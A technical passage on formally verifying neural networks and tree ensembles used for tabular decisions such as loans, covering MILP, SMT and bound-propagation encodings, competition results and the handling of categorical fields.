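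Branching on a category before branching on any unit can also help. In the example, t is at most zero when z = 0 and at least zero when z = 1, so fixing z to either value makes the unit stable and removes the need for q.

### Why the columns must stay whole

Many neural-network verifiers accept only continuous inputs. A user can encode a categorical input for them by letting each category column take any value between 0 and 1, with the columns still summing to 1. This relaxation is sound, but the verifier can fail to prove true properties.

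For example, a field with two categories might be written as columns z₁ and z₂, and a ReLU network might give it the score 0.3 − min(z₁, z₂). The network can compute the minimum because min(z₁, z₂) = z₂ − ReLU(z₂ − z₁).

| z₁ | z₂ | min(z₁, z₂) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **−0.2** |

Both actual categories are safe. The record with both columns at 0.5 fails, but no applicant can submit it. A verifier that is complete for continuous inputs will still report it as a counterexample because the network does output −0.2 there, and more computing time won't change that. If the verifier also drops the rule that the columns sum to 1, it allows the record with both columns at 1, which scores −0.7.

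Fractions are harmless in a purely linear model, because a mixture of categories scores no lower than the worst category in it. For the same reason, they don't change the computed range of a first-layer unit. False alarms begin after the first ReLU, because a mixture can switch units on and off in a pattern that no single category produces.

### SMT solvers and bound propagation

An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be satisfied. Here the formula describes an allowed record that the network refuses. The solver tentatively sets each unit on or off, checks whether the resulting linear constraints are compatible, and backtracks if they aren't. Reluplex, an early verifier of this kind and the predecessor of Marabou, split a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary. Unlike a MILP solver, an SMT solver normally answers only yes or no and doesn't report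 the smallest margin.

SMT solvers learn from the contradictions they find. In the version with score 0.25 − h, if the unit is on, then h ≤ t and t ≤ 0.2, while a refusal requires h ≥ 0.25. Adding the three inequalities gives 0.25 ≤ 0.2, which is impossible. The solver can record that "unit on" and "refused" never occur together and reuse this fact elsewhere in the search.

The list of inequalities to add, with the multiplier for each, is also a proof that anyone can check with simple arithmetic. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes a verifier that would store such a list for every branch it closes and combine the lists into one checkable proof. The paper includes a plan for experiments but no results. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term requirement for the annual competition.

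Bound propagation avoids solving a linear program at every step. For an unstable unit whose weighted sum lies between l and u, it replaces the kinked function with two straight lines:

αt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The program substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until it has a linear lower bound on the score in terms of the inputs alone. In the example, l = −0.2 and u = 0.2 give h ≤ 0.5t + 0.1. The score 0.25 − h is then at least 0.45 − 0.5x − 0.1z. This bound is lowest at x = 0.6 and z = 1, where it equals 0.05, so a few multiplications are enough to prove approval.

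In larger networks, the bounding lines leave gaps that add up across layers, so the leading tools combine bound propagation with branching. The best known, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α to tighten the bound, splits unstable units into on and off cases, and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. For small networks, it can also pass the ranges it computes to a MILP solver.

Treating each unit separately limits how tight the bounds can become. Inequalities over several units at once are tighter but take more computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute them for only a few units, chosen with the rules verifiers normally use to decide where to branch. With this addition, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries and took 17% less time. All the test networks classified handwritten digits.

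### Which tools accept categories

MILP solvers and general-purpose SMT solvers such as Z3 accept binary variables directly. Specialised network verifiers are faster on large networks but were designed for ranges of real numbers.

Most of these tools read properties in a format called VNN-LIB. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 1.0 couldn't express linear relations, so a user had no direct way to write that the columns of a field sum to 1. It could describe a union of boxes, though, so a user can enumerate the combinations of categories, writing one box for each with every column fixed at 0 or 1. Version 2.0, released in 2026, adds linear and non-linear arithmetic. This makes the sum easy to write, and the equation z(1 − z) = 0 would in principle force a column z to be 0 or 1. But tools don't yet support every construct, and in the 2026 competition they fell back on version 1.0 when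 they couldn't handle one.

Another way is to build the restriction into the network. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark does this with a second output that is positive whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The property then requires this output to be zero or less. One suitable function for a column z is

z − ReLU(2z − 1),

which equals z up to 0.5 and 1 − z above that, so it is zero only at 0 and 1. Splitting the added unit works like branching on the category. If the unit is off, the output condition becomes z ≤ 0, and if it is on, the condition becomes 1 − z ≤ 0. The cost is extra units for every column, plus weak bounds until the verifier has split them.

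| Approach | What keeps a column at 0 or 1 | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| MILP solver, such as Gurobi | a binary variable | proof or counterexample |
| SMT solver, such as Z3 | a Boolean or integer variable | proof or counterexample |
| verifier that reads VNN-LIB 1.0 | one box per combination | proof or counterexample, if the list is short enough |
| complete ReLU verifier | an extra output in the network | proof or counterexample |
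| SobolBox, a black-box tester | a search over zeros and ones only | counterexample only |

### How large a network the tools can handle

The annual competition had 16 regular benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and 24 in 2026. The 2026 regular track had 3,373 instances. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

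SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs a standard attack and then bound propagation without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner (1,007) but only 27% as many proofs (544). Most of the work in verification therefore goes into proving properties that are true.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Network parameters | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 sensor readings | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 |
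| generated images of a road obstacle | 5 | 500,000–68 million | 20 of 21 |
| small images, short time limit | 784–3,072 | 575,000–1.1 million | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Tools settled almost every instance of the road-obstacle benchmark, which has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, each confined to a small range. This is mildly encouraging for records, which usually have far fewer fields than a picture has pixels. But the comparison is imperfect, because the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes many of the easy instances, and one-hot encoding can turn a dozen fields into hundreds of columns.

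Some modest networks remain hard to verify. In tests for another benchmark, α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 properties for each of six image classifiers, all trained to be easy to certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. Overall, 5% of the runs timed out, but for one network 14% did. The competition used 60 of these properties, weighted towards the slow ones, and the winner settled 38.

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses records with both categorical and numerical fields. The closest are NN4Sys, whose networks make predictions for databases and video streaming, and SAT ReLU, whose inputs are binary but whose networks encode random logic puzzles. The 94% success rate therefore isn't an estimate for loan or fraud models. These models may well be easier to verify because they are smaller, but the competition hasn't tested this.

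### Using fewer binary variables

Since each binary variable can double the search, several recent papers try to remove some of them. Xu and colleagues start by observing that not every unstable unit in the last hidden layer needs one. If a unit's output h raises the score, minimising the score pushes h down to the lowest value that h ≥ 0 and h ≥ t allow, which is max(0, t), so the binary variable q is unnecessary. If the output lowers the score, minimisation pushes h up, and the solver needs q to stop it at max(0, t). In the examples above, the unit in 0.15 − h needs a binary variable, while the one in 0.3 − z₂ + ReLU(z₂ − z₁) doesn't.

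When positive and negative weights are equally common, this halves the number of binary variables in the last layer. Xu and colleagues prove that no such reduction is possible in earlier layers unless P = NP. Their verifier, LayerABS, therefore treats each layer in turn as if it were the last, and uses the reduction to compute tight ranges for that layer. These ranges make more units stable in later layers. LayerABS reduced verification time by up to 58% compared with MIPVerify, an established MILP verifier, up to 75% compared with Marabou and up to 67% compared with β-CROWN, an earlier member of the CROWN family.

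In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) number the pieces of an activation function in binary, so a function with k pieces needs about log₂ k binary variables, where one-hot coding needs k. For ReLU, which has two pieces, this halves the number from two to one, but the ordinary big-M encoding already uses only one. The method is more useful for functions with many pieces.

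Another option is to search for a better formulation of the same problem. In *FormuEvo* (2026), Yuan, Peng and colleagues had a language model propose equivalent formulations, timed each one with Gurobi, and gave the model the solver's statistics as feedback. On 100 network-verification problems with a ten-minute limit each, the number solved rose from 71 to 86 and the average time fell from 70 to 21 seconds. The network, property and solver stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from how the constraints were written.

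### Networks made of logic gates

A designer who can choose the model can avoid real numbers altogether. A logic-gate network replaces weighted sums with gates such as AND, NAND and XOR, each of which takes two bits and returns one. Training selects the type of each gate, while the wiring is random and fixed. The network counts the 1s among each class's output bits and predicts the class with the highest count.

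*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu et al., 2025) applies this design to tables. It encodes categories as one-hot columns and numbers in a thermometer code, where each bit records whether the value has reached a threshold. With thresholds at £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £50,000, an income of £42,000 becomes 1110, and moving to the next bucket changes one bit. The verification question then becomes a Boolean formula, which a SAT solver can decide exactly. The formula requires each categorical field to have exactly one category and each thermometer code to have no gaps, so the solver can't return an invalid encoding.

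They tested five datasets: German Credit, Law School, the COMPAS criminal-justice data and two versions of the Adult income data. The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each. The properties covered all possible pairs of similar records. In one experiment, the records in a pair could differ only in a sensitive category such as gender or ethnicity, and the researchers asked how confident the network had to be in its answer for the decision never to change. With a limit of eight hours per network, the solver finished for every dataset except German Credit, where it timed out on most networks with more than 100 gates per layer. German Credit has the most fields, 12 categorical and 4 numerical, and the researchers had already reduced each numerical field to five buckets.

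These are the most relevant results here for mixed records, but they don't cover categories and numbers changing together. The fairness experiment held the numbers fixed, and a second experiment varied the numbers but held the categories fixed. The encoding could allow both to vary at once, but the search would be larger. The networks are also tiny, and sorting numbers into buckets limits their accuracy, with the best configuration reaching about 83% on the Adult data. Verification was still far easier than for ordinary networks on similar tables. Kresse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a plain SMT encoding could reach a verdict on only one network within three days.

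### When the training records may be wrong

So far the model has been fixed and only the applicant's record has been uncertain, but errors in the training data change the model itself. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) extends the encoding to cover these errors. Its constraints describe one whole step of training: the network's output on the uncertain records, its error, the resulting gradients and the updated weights. The weights are now unknowns too, and multiplying them by unknown inputs makes the constraints bilinear, so the encoding becomes a mixed-integer bilinear program.

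Encoding the whole training run would take far too much computation, so after each step the method computes the lowest and highest possible value of every weight, which takes two optimisations per weight, and starts the next step from these ranges. A prediction is certified if it stays the same for every combination of weights in the final ranges. This test is sound, but it can fail to prove true properties, because the ranges include combinations that no version of the data would produce.

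One test used a health survey of 714 adults over 50, with 14 categorical fields. Some people hadn't answered the questions on mental health. The researchers let each missing answer be any valid category, using one-hot columns that sum to 1, and could still certify 98.6% of the test predictions. When they did the same for missing answers in every field, the rate was 95.8%. It fell to 91.5% when they assumed people might have reported their mental health as one level better than it was. The model was right only 56.3% of the time, which means many of the predictions certified as stable were wrong.

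The amount of computation grows quickly. With 10 records per training step and a small numerical error, the solver explored 4 branches in the first two steps. With 100 records and an error ten times larger, it explored 174,552. The other test datasets were similarly small, so the method is far from handling a lender's archive of millions of loans.

### What remains beyond exact encoding

A MILP can describe a network exactly only if the network is piecewise linear. Tabular foundation models and large language models are usually transformers, which don't meet this condition. Their attention layers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input, then apply softmax, which contains exponentials.

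Li and colleagues bound a smooth activation function between two step functions and prove that, with fine enough steps, the method can certify any decision with a margin above zero. But finer steps need more binary variables. The CROWN family uses straight-line bounds for transformers, as it does for ReLU. The vision transformers used to test this in the 2026 competition had two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a tabular foundation model or a large language model.

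Tabular foundation models are a further difficulty because they take the labelled rows as part of their input, so a proof must also cover possible errors in old rows. A proof for one applicant might therefore have to cover thousands of uncertain rows. For a language model, every position in the text is a categorical field with tens of thousands of possible values.

One way around this is to verify only a small part of the system. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies them. The proof covers only the small network, and only for inputs within a box, meaning a set range for each number. A reworded sentence has no guarantee if the language model gives it numbers outside the box.

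A lender could also train a simpler model to imitate the foundation model, as Tanna and colleagues did with XGBoost, and verify the simpler model instead. The guarantee would then cover only the simpler model, so the lender would have to use it to make the decisions.

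## Exact verification of tree ensembles

Tree ensembles are well suited to exact verification. Their output changes only at fixed thresholds, so the verifier doesn't have to approximate any curves. The difficulty is searching the many combinations of leaves.

### From leaves to boxes

To find a leaf's box, the region of inputs that reach it, a program starts with the full range of every field and narrows one range at each split on the way down to the leaf. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, illustrate this with an invented loan model of three trees. Its fields are income (0 to 1,000), race (a code from 0 to 4) and age (0 to 100). The first tree has three leaves:

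| Leaf | Income | Race code | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 300 | below 2 | any |
| 2 | 300 or more | below 2 | any |
| 3 | any | 2 or more | any |

The three trees have three, four and two leaves, which makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations of leaves. An applicant with an income of 500, race code 1 and age 40 reaches the second leaf of the first tree, worth 0.85, and leaves worth 0.70 and 0.72 in the other two, for a total of 2.27. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−total</sup>), converts this total to about 0.91. The model approves the applicant because this is above the threshold of 0.5.

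The boxes of those three leaves overlap where income is at least 300 and below 600, the race code is below 2 and age is below 50. This region is also a box, because the overlap of several ranges is always a range. Everyone in it reaches the same three leaves and scores 2.27, so one evaluation covers them all.

Zhao and colleagues state a general lemma that the boxes of all the leaf combinations cover the whole input space without overlapping, and that the output is constant inside each box. A verifier could therefore list the combinations, discard those whose boxes are empty or lie outside the perturbation set, and look up the score of each remaining one. This is feasible for 24 combinations but not for the 64<sup>300</sup> of a production ensemble, so practical methods have to find the worst combination without listing them all.

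### A tree ensemble as a mixed-integer program

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, hand this search to a MILP solver. Their encoding has a binary variable for each distinct split and a variable between 0 and 1 for each leaf. Tree B of the bank's two-tree loan model shows how it works. Let r be 1 when the debt ratio is at most 0.35, i be 1 when income is at most £40,000, and f be 1 when the applicant lives with family. The four leaves, worth −4, +2, −2 and +1, get the variables b₁ to b₄:

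b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ = 1
b₂ + b₃ + b₄ = r
b₃ + b₄ ≤ i ≤ 1 − b₂
b₃ ≤ f ≤ 1 − b₄

The first line makes the leaf variables add up to 1, and the other lines tie them to the splits. If r, i and f are all 1, the second, third and fourth lines force b₁, b₂ and b₄ to 0, respectively. That leaves b₃ = 1, the leaf for a low-income applicant who lives with family. The tree's output is −4b₁ + 2b₂ − 2b₃ + b₄, and the ensemble's score is the sum of its trees' outputs.

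Once the split variables are fixed, the leaf variables can only be 0 or 1, so the solver only needs to branch on the splits. Unlike the usual encoding of a ReLU network, this encoding needs no big-M constants. If twenty trees split income at £40,000, they all share the variable i₄₀. If some trees also split at £30,000, the constraint i₃₀ ≤ i₄₀ encodes the fact that anyone with an income below £30,000 is also below £40,000.

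Kantchelian and colleagues add one more constraint for a one-hot field with K categories. Each column has a split variable that equals 1 when the column is below 0.5, and these K variables must sum to K − 1, so exactly one column is switched on. This rules out impossible applicants, such as one listed as both renting and living with family.

Their program minimises the distance to a record with a different decision. Within a box, only the closest point matters. For example, an applicant on £42,000 needs a shift of £2,000 to get below the £40,000 threshold. The distance is therefore a weighted sum of split variables, and it can measure the number of changed fields, the total shift, the squared Euclidean distance or, with one extra variable, the largest single shift. For a joint budget, a verifier can instead limit the allowed changes to the record and minimise the score. If income can only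 be between £38,000 and £46,000, the result of every split on an income threshold outside that range is known, so its variable can be removed. The limit on changed categories works as it does for neural networks.

The same paper proves that the search is NP-complete by rewriting 3-SAT, a known hard problem, as a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Each clause becomes a tree with three levels of splits. The leaf reached when the clause is false scores minus the number of clauses, and every other leaf scores +1. With 13 clauses, an assignment that satisfies them all scores 13. A single false clause contributes −13, and the other twelve trees can add at most 12, so the total is −1 or lower. Finding an input with a positive score therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.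 Every field in this construction can be a yes-or-no category, so the search remains NP-complete even with no numerical inputs and only three levels of splits per tree.

Typical cases can be much easier. Kantchelian and colleagues trained models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, and the solver Gurobi found the smallest changes that flipped the predictions of an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4. The tree ensembles were as accurate as the best other models, but smaller changes could flip their predictions. The researchers then trained 1,000 trees of depth 6 on more than 11 million altered images. The search on that model was still running after a day. The new model was harder to fool by changing a few pixels completely, but easier to fool with small shifts across many pixels. A bank that hardens its model against wrong categories should therefore recheck it against numerical drift.

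### Which leaves can occur together

A single tree can be verified exactly without a solver. For each leaf, Chen and colleagues compute how much each field would have to change for the input to fall in the leaf's box, and take the largest of these changes as the distance to the leaf. The distance to the nearest leaf with a different decision is the smallest change that can alter the decision. This takes one pass through the tree, so the running time is proportional to the number of nodes.

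An ensemble can be represented as a graph with one point for each leaf that the perturbation set can reach. A line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. In an ensemble of K trees, some record reaches a given set of K leaves exactly when every pair of them is joined, which makes the set a clique.

Checking pairs is enough because boxes that overlap in pairs also share a common point. If every two of several ranges overlap, the highest lower end lies below the lowest upper end, so all the ranges share at least one point. Applying this to each field in turn gives a point that lies in every box.

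The graph gives a more precise limit on the running time. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d fields, counting every one-hot column as a field, the number of steps is at most on the order of n<sup>K</sup> or (2Kn)<sup>d</sup>, whichever is smaller. For 300 trees with 64 leaves each, the second expression is 38,400<sup>d</sup>, which is about 1.5 billion for two fields but 10<sup>55</sup> for twelve.

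For larger problems, Chen and colleagues merge the trees in small groups. The program finds the lowest total in each group, counting only leaf combinations that can occur, and then adds up these totals. In the two-tree loan model, merging removes the impossible pair of +1 and −2, because the two boxes don't overlap once the housing field has a single value. The lowest remaining total is 1, which proves approval. In a large ensemble, the sum over groups is still a sound lower bound. Merging more trees tightens it, but each further level of merging takes much longer.

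Their 2019 tests compared this method with the MILP on boosted trees. The last column shows how much of the exact safe distance the faster method could prove.

| Dataset | MILP, time per record | Merging, time per record | Share of safe distance proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | 0.012 s | 0.001 s | 99% |
| diabetes | 0.061 s | 0.018 s | 86% |
| web spam | 47 s | 0.4 s | 66% |
| forest cover types | 355 s | 3.4 s | 79% |
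| particle physics (HIGGS) | 68 min | 1.3 s | 79% |

Solving the MILP with fractional values allowed for its binary variables still took 50 minutes per record on HIGGS and proved only about an eighth of the true safe distance.

### Following the most dangerous combination

Much of the running time of merging goes to combinations of leaves that could never change the decision. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, which builds combinations one leaf at a time and always extends the one that could move the ensemble's output furthest toward a different decision. To rank an unfinished combination, Veritas adds up the values of the leaves already chosen, then adds the value of the compatible leaf in each remaining tree that moves the output furthest in that direction.

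In the loan model, with the applicant salaried and the debt ratio at most 0.34, the search for the lowest total goes as follows:

1. Tree A offers two leaves. The leaf for renters is worth +1, and the lowest compatible leaf in tree B is also +1, so this branch can't go below 2.
2. The leaf for owners and people living with family is worth +3. The lowest compatible leaf in tree B is −2, so this branch can't go below 1.
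3. The search extends the branch with the lower bound, adds the −2 leaf and reaches a complete combination with a total of 1.
4. The other branch can't go below 2, so 1 is the minimum and the search ends.

Veritas is also useful if it runs out of time, because the lowest bound among the unfinished branches is always a lower bound on the score. A second setting gives less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees, so the search completes combinations sooner. Each complete combination corresponds to a real record, so its score is an upper bound on the minimum. The search can stop when the lower bound rises above zero, which proves the decision stable, or when it finds a record that scores zero or less, which is a counterexample.

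Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with Chen and colleagues' method on 2,160 random problems for each of four datasets. The ensembles had 25 to 500 trees of depth 3 to 8, and each problem had a 30-second limit. Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as the older method. One of the datasets, Allstate insurance claims, has 116 categorical and 14 numerical fields. On this and two other datasets, the gap between the upper and lower bounds was at most 50% of the upper bound in more than 95% of problems with Veritas, compared with no more than 11% with the older method. However, these problems put random ranges on the fields and didn't limit how many categories could change.

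Veritas can enforce such limits by rejecting a partial combination as soon as no allowed record fits it. One test used a football model with 126 trees of depth 10. Its inputs were numerical ball positions and one-hot action types such as "pass" or "shot". Veritas searched for the pass that would most increase the chance of a goal, with exactly one action type switched on per action. In another test, it could add only a fixed number of words to a video's title and description. A joint budget for a loan application likewise needs numerical ranges, one category per field and a limit on the number of changes.

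### Decisions with more than two outcomes

A bank may approve an application, refuse it or refer it to a member of staff. An ensemble making this decision computes a score for each outcome and chooses the outcome with the highest score. Verifiers designed for two outcomes usually compare one pair at a time, by subtracting one score from the other. They can prove that a refusal stays a refusal by showing that no other outcome ever outscores "refuse". But pairwise comparisons aren't enough to find out whether a refusal could become an approval, because approval would have to outscore both alternatives on the same record.

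*Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) gives a counterexample with three classes and three trees. Pairwise searches find one record where the first class beats the second and another where it beats the third, but no record exists where it beats both. For a 32-year-old with a body-mass index of 20 and a height of 175, the class counts are 15, 6 and 18, so the first class beats only the second. At a height of 201, the counts are 16, 20 and 8, so it beats only the third.

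The researchers tested 136,000 such targeted questions. On six real datasets, the pairwise method was inconclusive in 7% to 30% of cases for boosted trees and in 9% to 27% for random forests. The researchers call these results incorrect in their abstract, which is true if a program treats two successful pairwise searches as a successful attack. This mistake produces false alarms but no false proofs, because the target outcome is unreachable if any pairwise search finds nothing. Of all the questions about boosted trees on a letter-recognition dataset, 14% were inconclusive with a reachable target and another 16% were inconclusive with an unreachable one.

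Their corrected version of Veritas compares the target with its strongest rival throughout the search. This takes longer for boosted trees because the search must consider the trees of every class at once. It still averaged under a second per question on every dataset, although most of these ensembles had only 10 or 20 trees per class.

### What is fast and what is still slow

Devos and colleagues (2024) write that the MILP is still the most widely used approach and that SMT solvers are usually much slower. An SMT solver can be fast enough when the model has few inputs. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses an SMT solver to check models that predict how far the ground moves sideways in an earthquake. Each check of a single XGBoost ensemble took less than a second. In one check, the solver found a violation in 0.19 seconds, while a grid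 search with 200 values per field found none in 1.6 billion evaluations.

Standard tools can still fail on ensembles with hundreds of input fields. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, trained LightGBM models of up to 500 trees and allowed each verifier 10 seconds per record. On a web-spam dataset with 254 fields, the MILP timed out on more than 90% of records when an attacker could change one to three fields by any amount. Another exact tool, SILVA, left many records undecided when every field could shift by a small amount. For the largest shift, it could show only that the share of records both correctly classified and stable was between 61% and 97%.

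A loan record may well be easier to verify, because narrow ranges rule out most splits in advance. But a budget that allows several categories to change leaves many one-hot columns free to vary.

A bank that has to check thousands of applicants can reuse earlier results. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, noticed that counterexamples for the same model tend to change the same few fields. Their method first fixes all the other fields, prunes the branches that become unreachable and searches the smaller trees. This made the MILP nine times faster on average and Veritas four times faster. The gain comes from records that have a counterexample, because if the smaller search finds nothing, a proof still requires searching the full ensemble.

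### How trees handle categories

All these methods, as published, assume that every split compares one field with a threshold. Software for training trees represents categories in several ways, some of which fit this assumption better than others.

Trees can split on one-hot columns directly, usually with a threshold of 0.5. Fractional values cause less trouble than in a neural network, since an input with a column at 0.3 reaches the same leaves as one with that column at 0. But if three housing columns are each one third, they add up to 1 and the input still reaches the leaves of an applicant with no housing type. The verifier therefore has to count the columns above the threshold, as Kantchelian and colleagues do, instead of adding up their values.

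**Integer codes** impose a false order on categories. In Zhao and colleagues' loan model, the first tree splits race at 2, which puts codes 0 and 1 on one side and codes 2, 3 and 4 on the other. Isolating code 3 takes two splits. Verification can still be exact for the model as trained, as long as the perturbation set doesn't depend on the distance between codes. Zhao and colleagues let a sensitive field such as race change to any other value.

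**Set-membership splits** divide the categories into two groups, for example {temporary, unemployed} and {salaried, self-employed}. LightGBM and recent versions of XGBoost can train such splits directly. A leaf's box then consists of a range for each numerical field and a set of categories for each categorical field. The boxes still cover every record without overlapping, and the output is constant within each box.

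**Category statistics** are CatBoost's usual encoding for long lists of categories, and it one-hot encodes short ones. For a long list, CatBoost replaces each category with a number based on the outcomes of training records in that category. If the numbers for salaried, self-employed, temporary and unemployed were 0.92, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40, a threshold at 0.80 would have the same effect as the set split above. A verifier that treats the statistic as an ordinary number will also check values such as 0.88, which no category has. CatBoost can also compute statistics for combinations of fields, so changing one category may alter several inputs at once.

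Checking leaves in pairs is not enough when trees split on sets of categories. Suppose three trees have leaves for {renting, owning}, {owning, living with family} and {renting, living with family}. Every two of these sets share a housing type, but no housing type is in all three. The same happens with one-hot columns when three leaves require "not living with family", "not renting" and "not owning". A program that checks only pairs would accept this impossible combination, so its results would still be sound but no longer complete. To remain exact, the program must track which categories are still possible as it adds leaves.

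A MILP can represent a set split with one equation. If z₃ and z₄ are the columns for "temporary" and "unemployed", then s = z₃ + z₄ is 1 when the employment type is in the set and 0 otherwise. The alternative is to replace each set split in the tree with a series of one-hot splits. This works with any verifier that handles one-hot fields correctly, but a set of 100 merchant codes would need up to 100 splits in a row, with a copy of the subtree below each.

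| Method | One-hot fields | Set-membership splits |
|---|---|---|
| MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues | exact, with one constraint per field | exact, if the user adds one equation per set |
| merging method of Chen and colleagues | sound; exact if run once per combination of categories | after conversion to one-hot splits |
| Veritas | exact, with a one-category-per-field rule | after conversion to one-hot splits |

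Some current versions of the software may accept more than the published methods do. Users should still check how the verifier reads the model file, because if it imports the splits incorrectly, the proof doesn't apply to the model in use.

### Training ensembles that are easy to verify

A designer can restrict the trees instead of building a faster verifier. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro et al., 2023) defines a *large-spread* ensemble as one in which any two thresholds on the same field in different trees lie more than 2k apart, where k is the largest allowed change. A field with value v can move only between v − k and v + k, a window 2k wide, so a change in one field can cross thresholds in at most one tree.

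In their example, three trees vote, and a field with the value 11 can change by at most k = 2. The first tree's threshold is 10 and the second's is 12. Lowering the value to 9 makes the first tree wrong, and raising it to 13 makes the second wrong. No single value makes both wrong, so the majority is always right, even though two of the three trees fail when checked separately. In an ordinary ensemble, a verifier has to work out which trees can be wrong at the same time. The thresholds 12 and 17, by contrast, are more than 4 apart, so no field value is within 2 of both.

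These conflicts can't arise in a large-spread ensemble. If every field can shift by up to k at the same time (an ℓ∞ budget), the verifier finds the most damaging reachable leaf in each tree and adds up the damage. This shortcut failed on the bank's two-tree model, but it is exact here. Calzavara and colleagues (2025) prove that, for boosted trees, the shortcut takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

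The problem becomes harder when one limit covers the changes to all the trees combined, such as a limit on the total shift or on Euclidean distance. An attacker then has to choose which trees to use the allowed change on. This resembles the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. Each reachable leaf is an item, the loss of score is its value, and the required change is its weight. The attacker can take at most one leaf per tree.

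Calzavara and colleagues prove that this version is NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles. They solve it with a table that records the greatest possible loss for each budget as trees are added one at a time. The method is pseudo-polynomial, so its running time grows with the value of the budget expressed as a whole number. A Euclidean budget with many decimal places becomes a large whole number, so the method may have to round it. Rounding keeps the result sound but can cause false alarms.

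Their hardness theorem also covers the ℓ0 budget, which limits the number of changed fields and is the most important case for categorical fields. This is hard to reconcile with their own algorithm, which runs in polynomial time for ℓ0 because a budget larger than the number of fields is never useful, so the table stays small.

#### Speed and accuracy

The 2023 method trains an ordinary random forest, selects trees from it and moves thresholds that are too close together. The 2025 method changes LightGBM's training so that once a tree has used a threshold, later trees can't use any other threshold on the same field that would break the spread condition.

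The 2025 paper claims verification up to 100 times faster than with existing tools, and some of its measurements show a larger gap. On 500 clothing images with the largest shift, SILVA took 3,448 seconds on an ordinary ensemble, while the new verifier took 4 seconds on a large-spread ensemble of the same size. SILVA was faster on handwritten digits with the smallest shift, however, taking 1 second while the new verifier took 13 seconds.

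Accuracy fell only slightly, if at all, in these tests. With an ℓ∞ budget, it matched that of ordinary boosted trees to two decimal places. With the other budgets, it fell by at most 0.03, from 0.99 to 0.96 on web spam. On two Twitter spam datasets, with 15 and 25 fields, the largest drop was 0.02.

These results may not carry over to lending. The tests on web spam used ℓ∞ shifts of 0.0004 to 0.0008, so thresholds could be very close together. If a bank wants to allow an error of £4,000 in income, thresholds in different trees must be more than £8,000 apart. If all income thresholds lie between £10,000 and £100,000, at most 12 trees can use income. An ordinary ensemble has hundreds of trees, and many of them would probably use such an informative field.

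#### What the spread condition means for categories

The condition is even stricter for one-hot columns. A column is either 0 or 1, so useful thresholds lie between these values and are less than 1 apart. Changing a category requires a column to change by 1. With k = 1, thresholds in different trees would have to be more than 2 apart, which is impossible, so only one tree in the ensemble can use a given column. The ℓ0 version has the same restriction because two thresholds count as at most 1 apart, while the condition again requires more than 2.

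The answer can still be inexact if different trees use columns from the same categorical field. Suppose one tree uses the "salaried" column and another uses the "temporary" column. A change from salaried to temporary affects both trees, but the verifier treats the columns as independent and may consider an applicant who belongs to no category. To avoid this, all the columns of a categorical field have to stay in one tree. The bank's two-tree model breaks this rule because both trees use the housing field.

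If a designer accepts the restriction, exact verification of a joint budget becomes easy, provided each numerical field has its own range. Numerical thresholds in different trees must be more than twice the allowed error apart, and each categorical field must belong to one tree. The trees then interact only through the limit on changed categories. For each tree, the verifier computes the largest loss of score for every possible number of changes. Here is an invented example with three trees, in which the numbers can drift in every column:

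| Tree | No category changed | Up to one changed | Up to two changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

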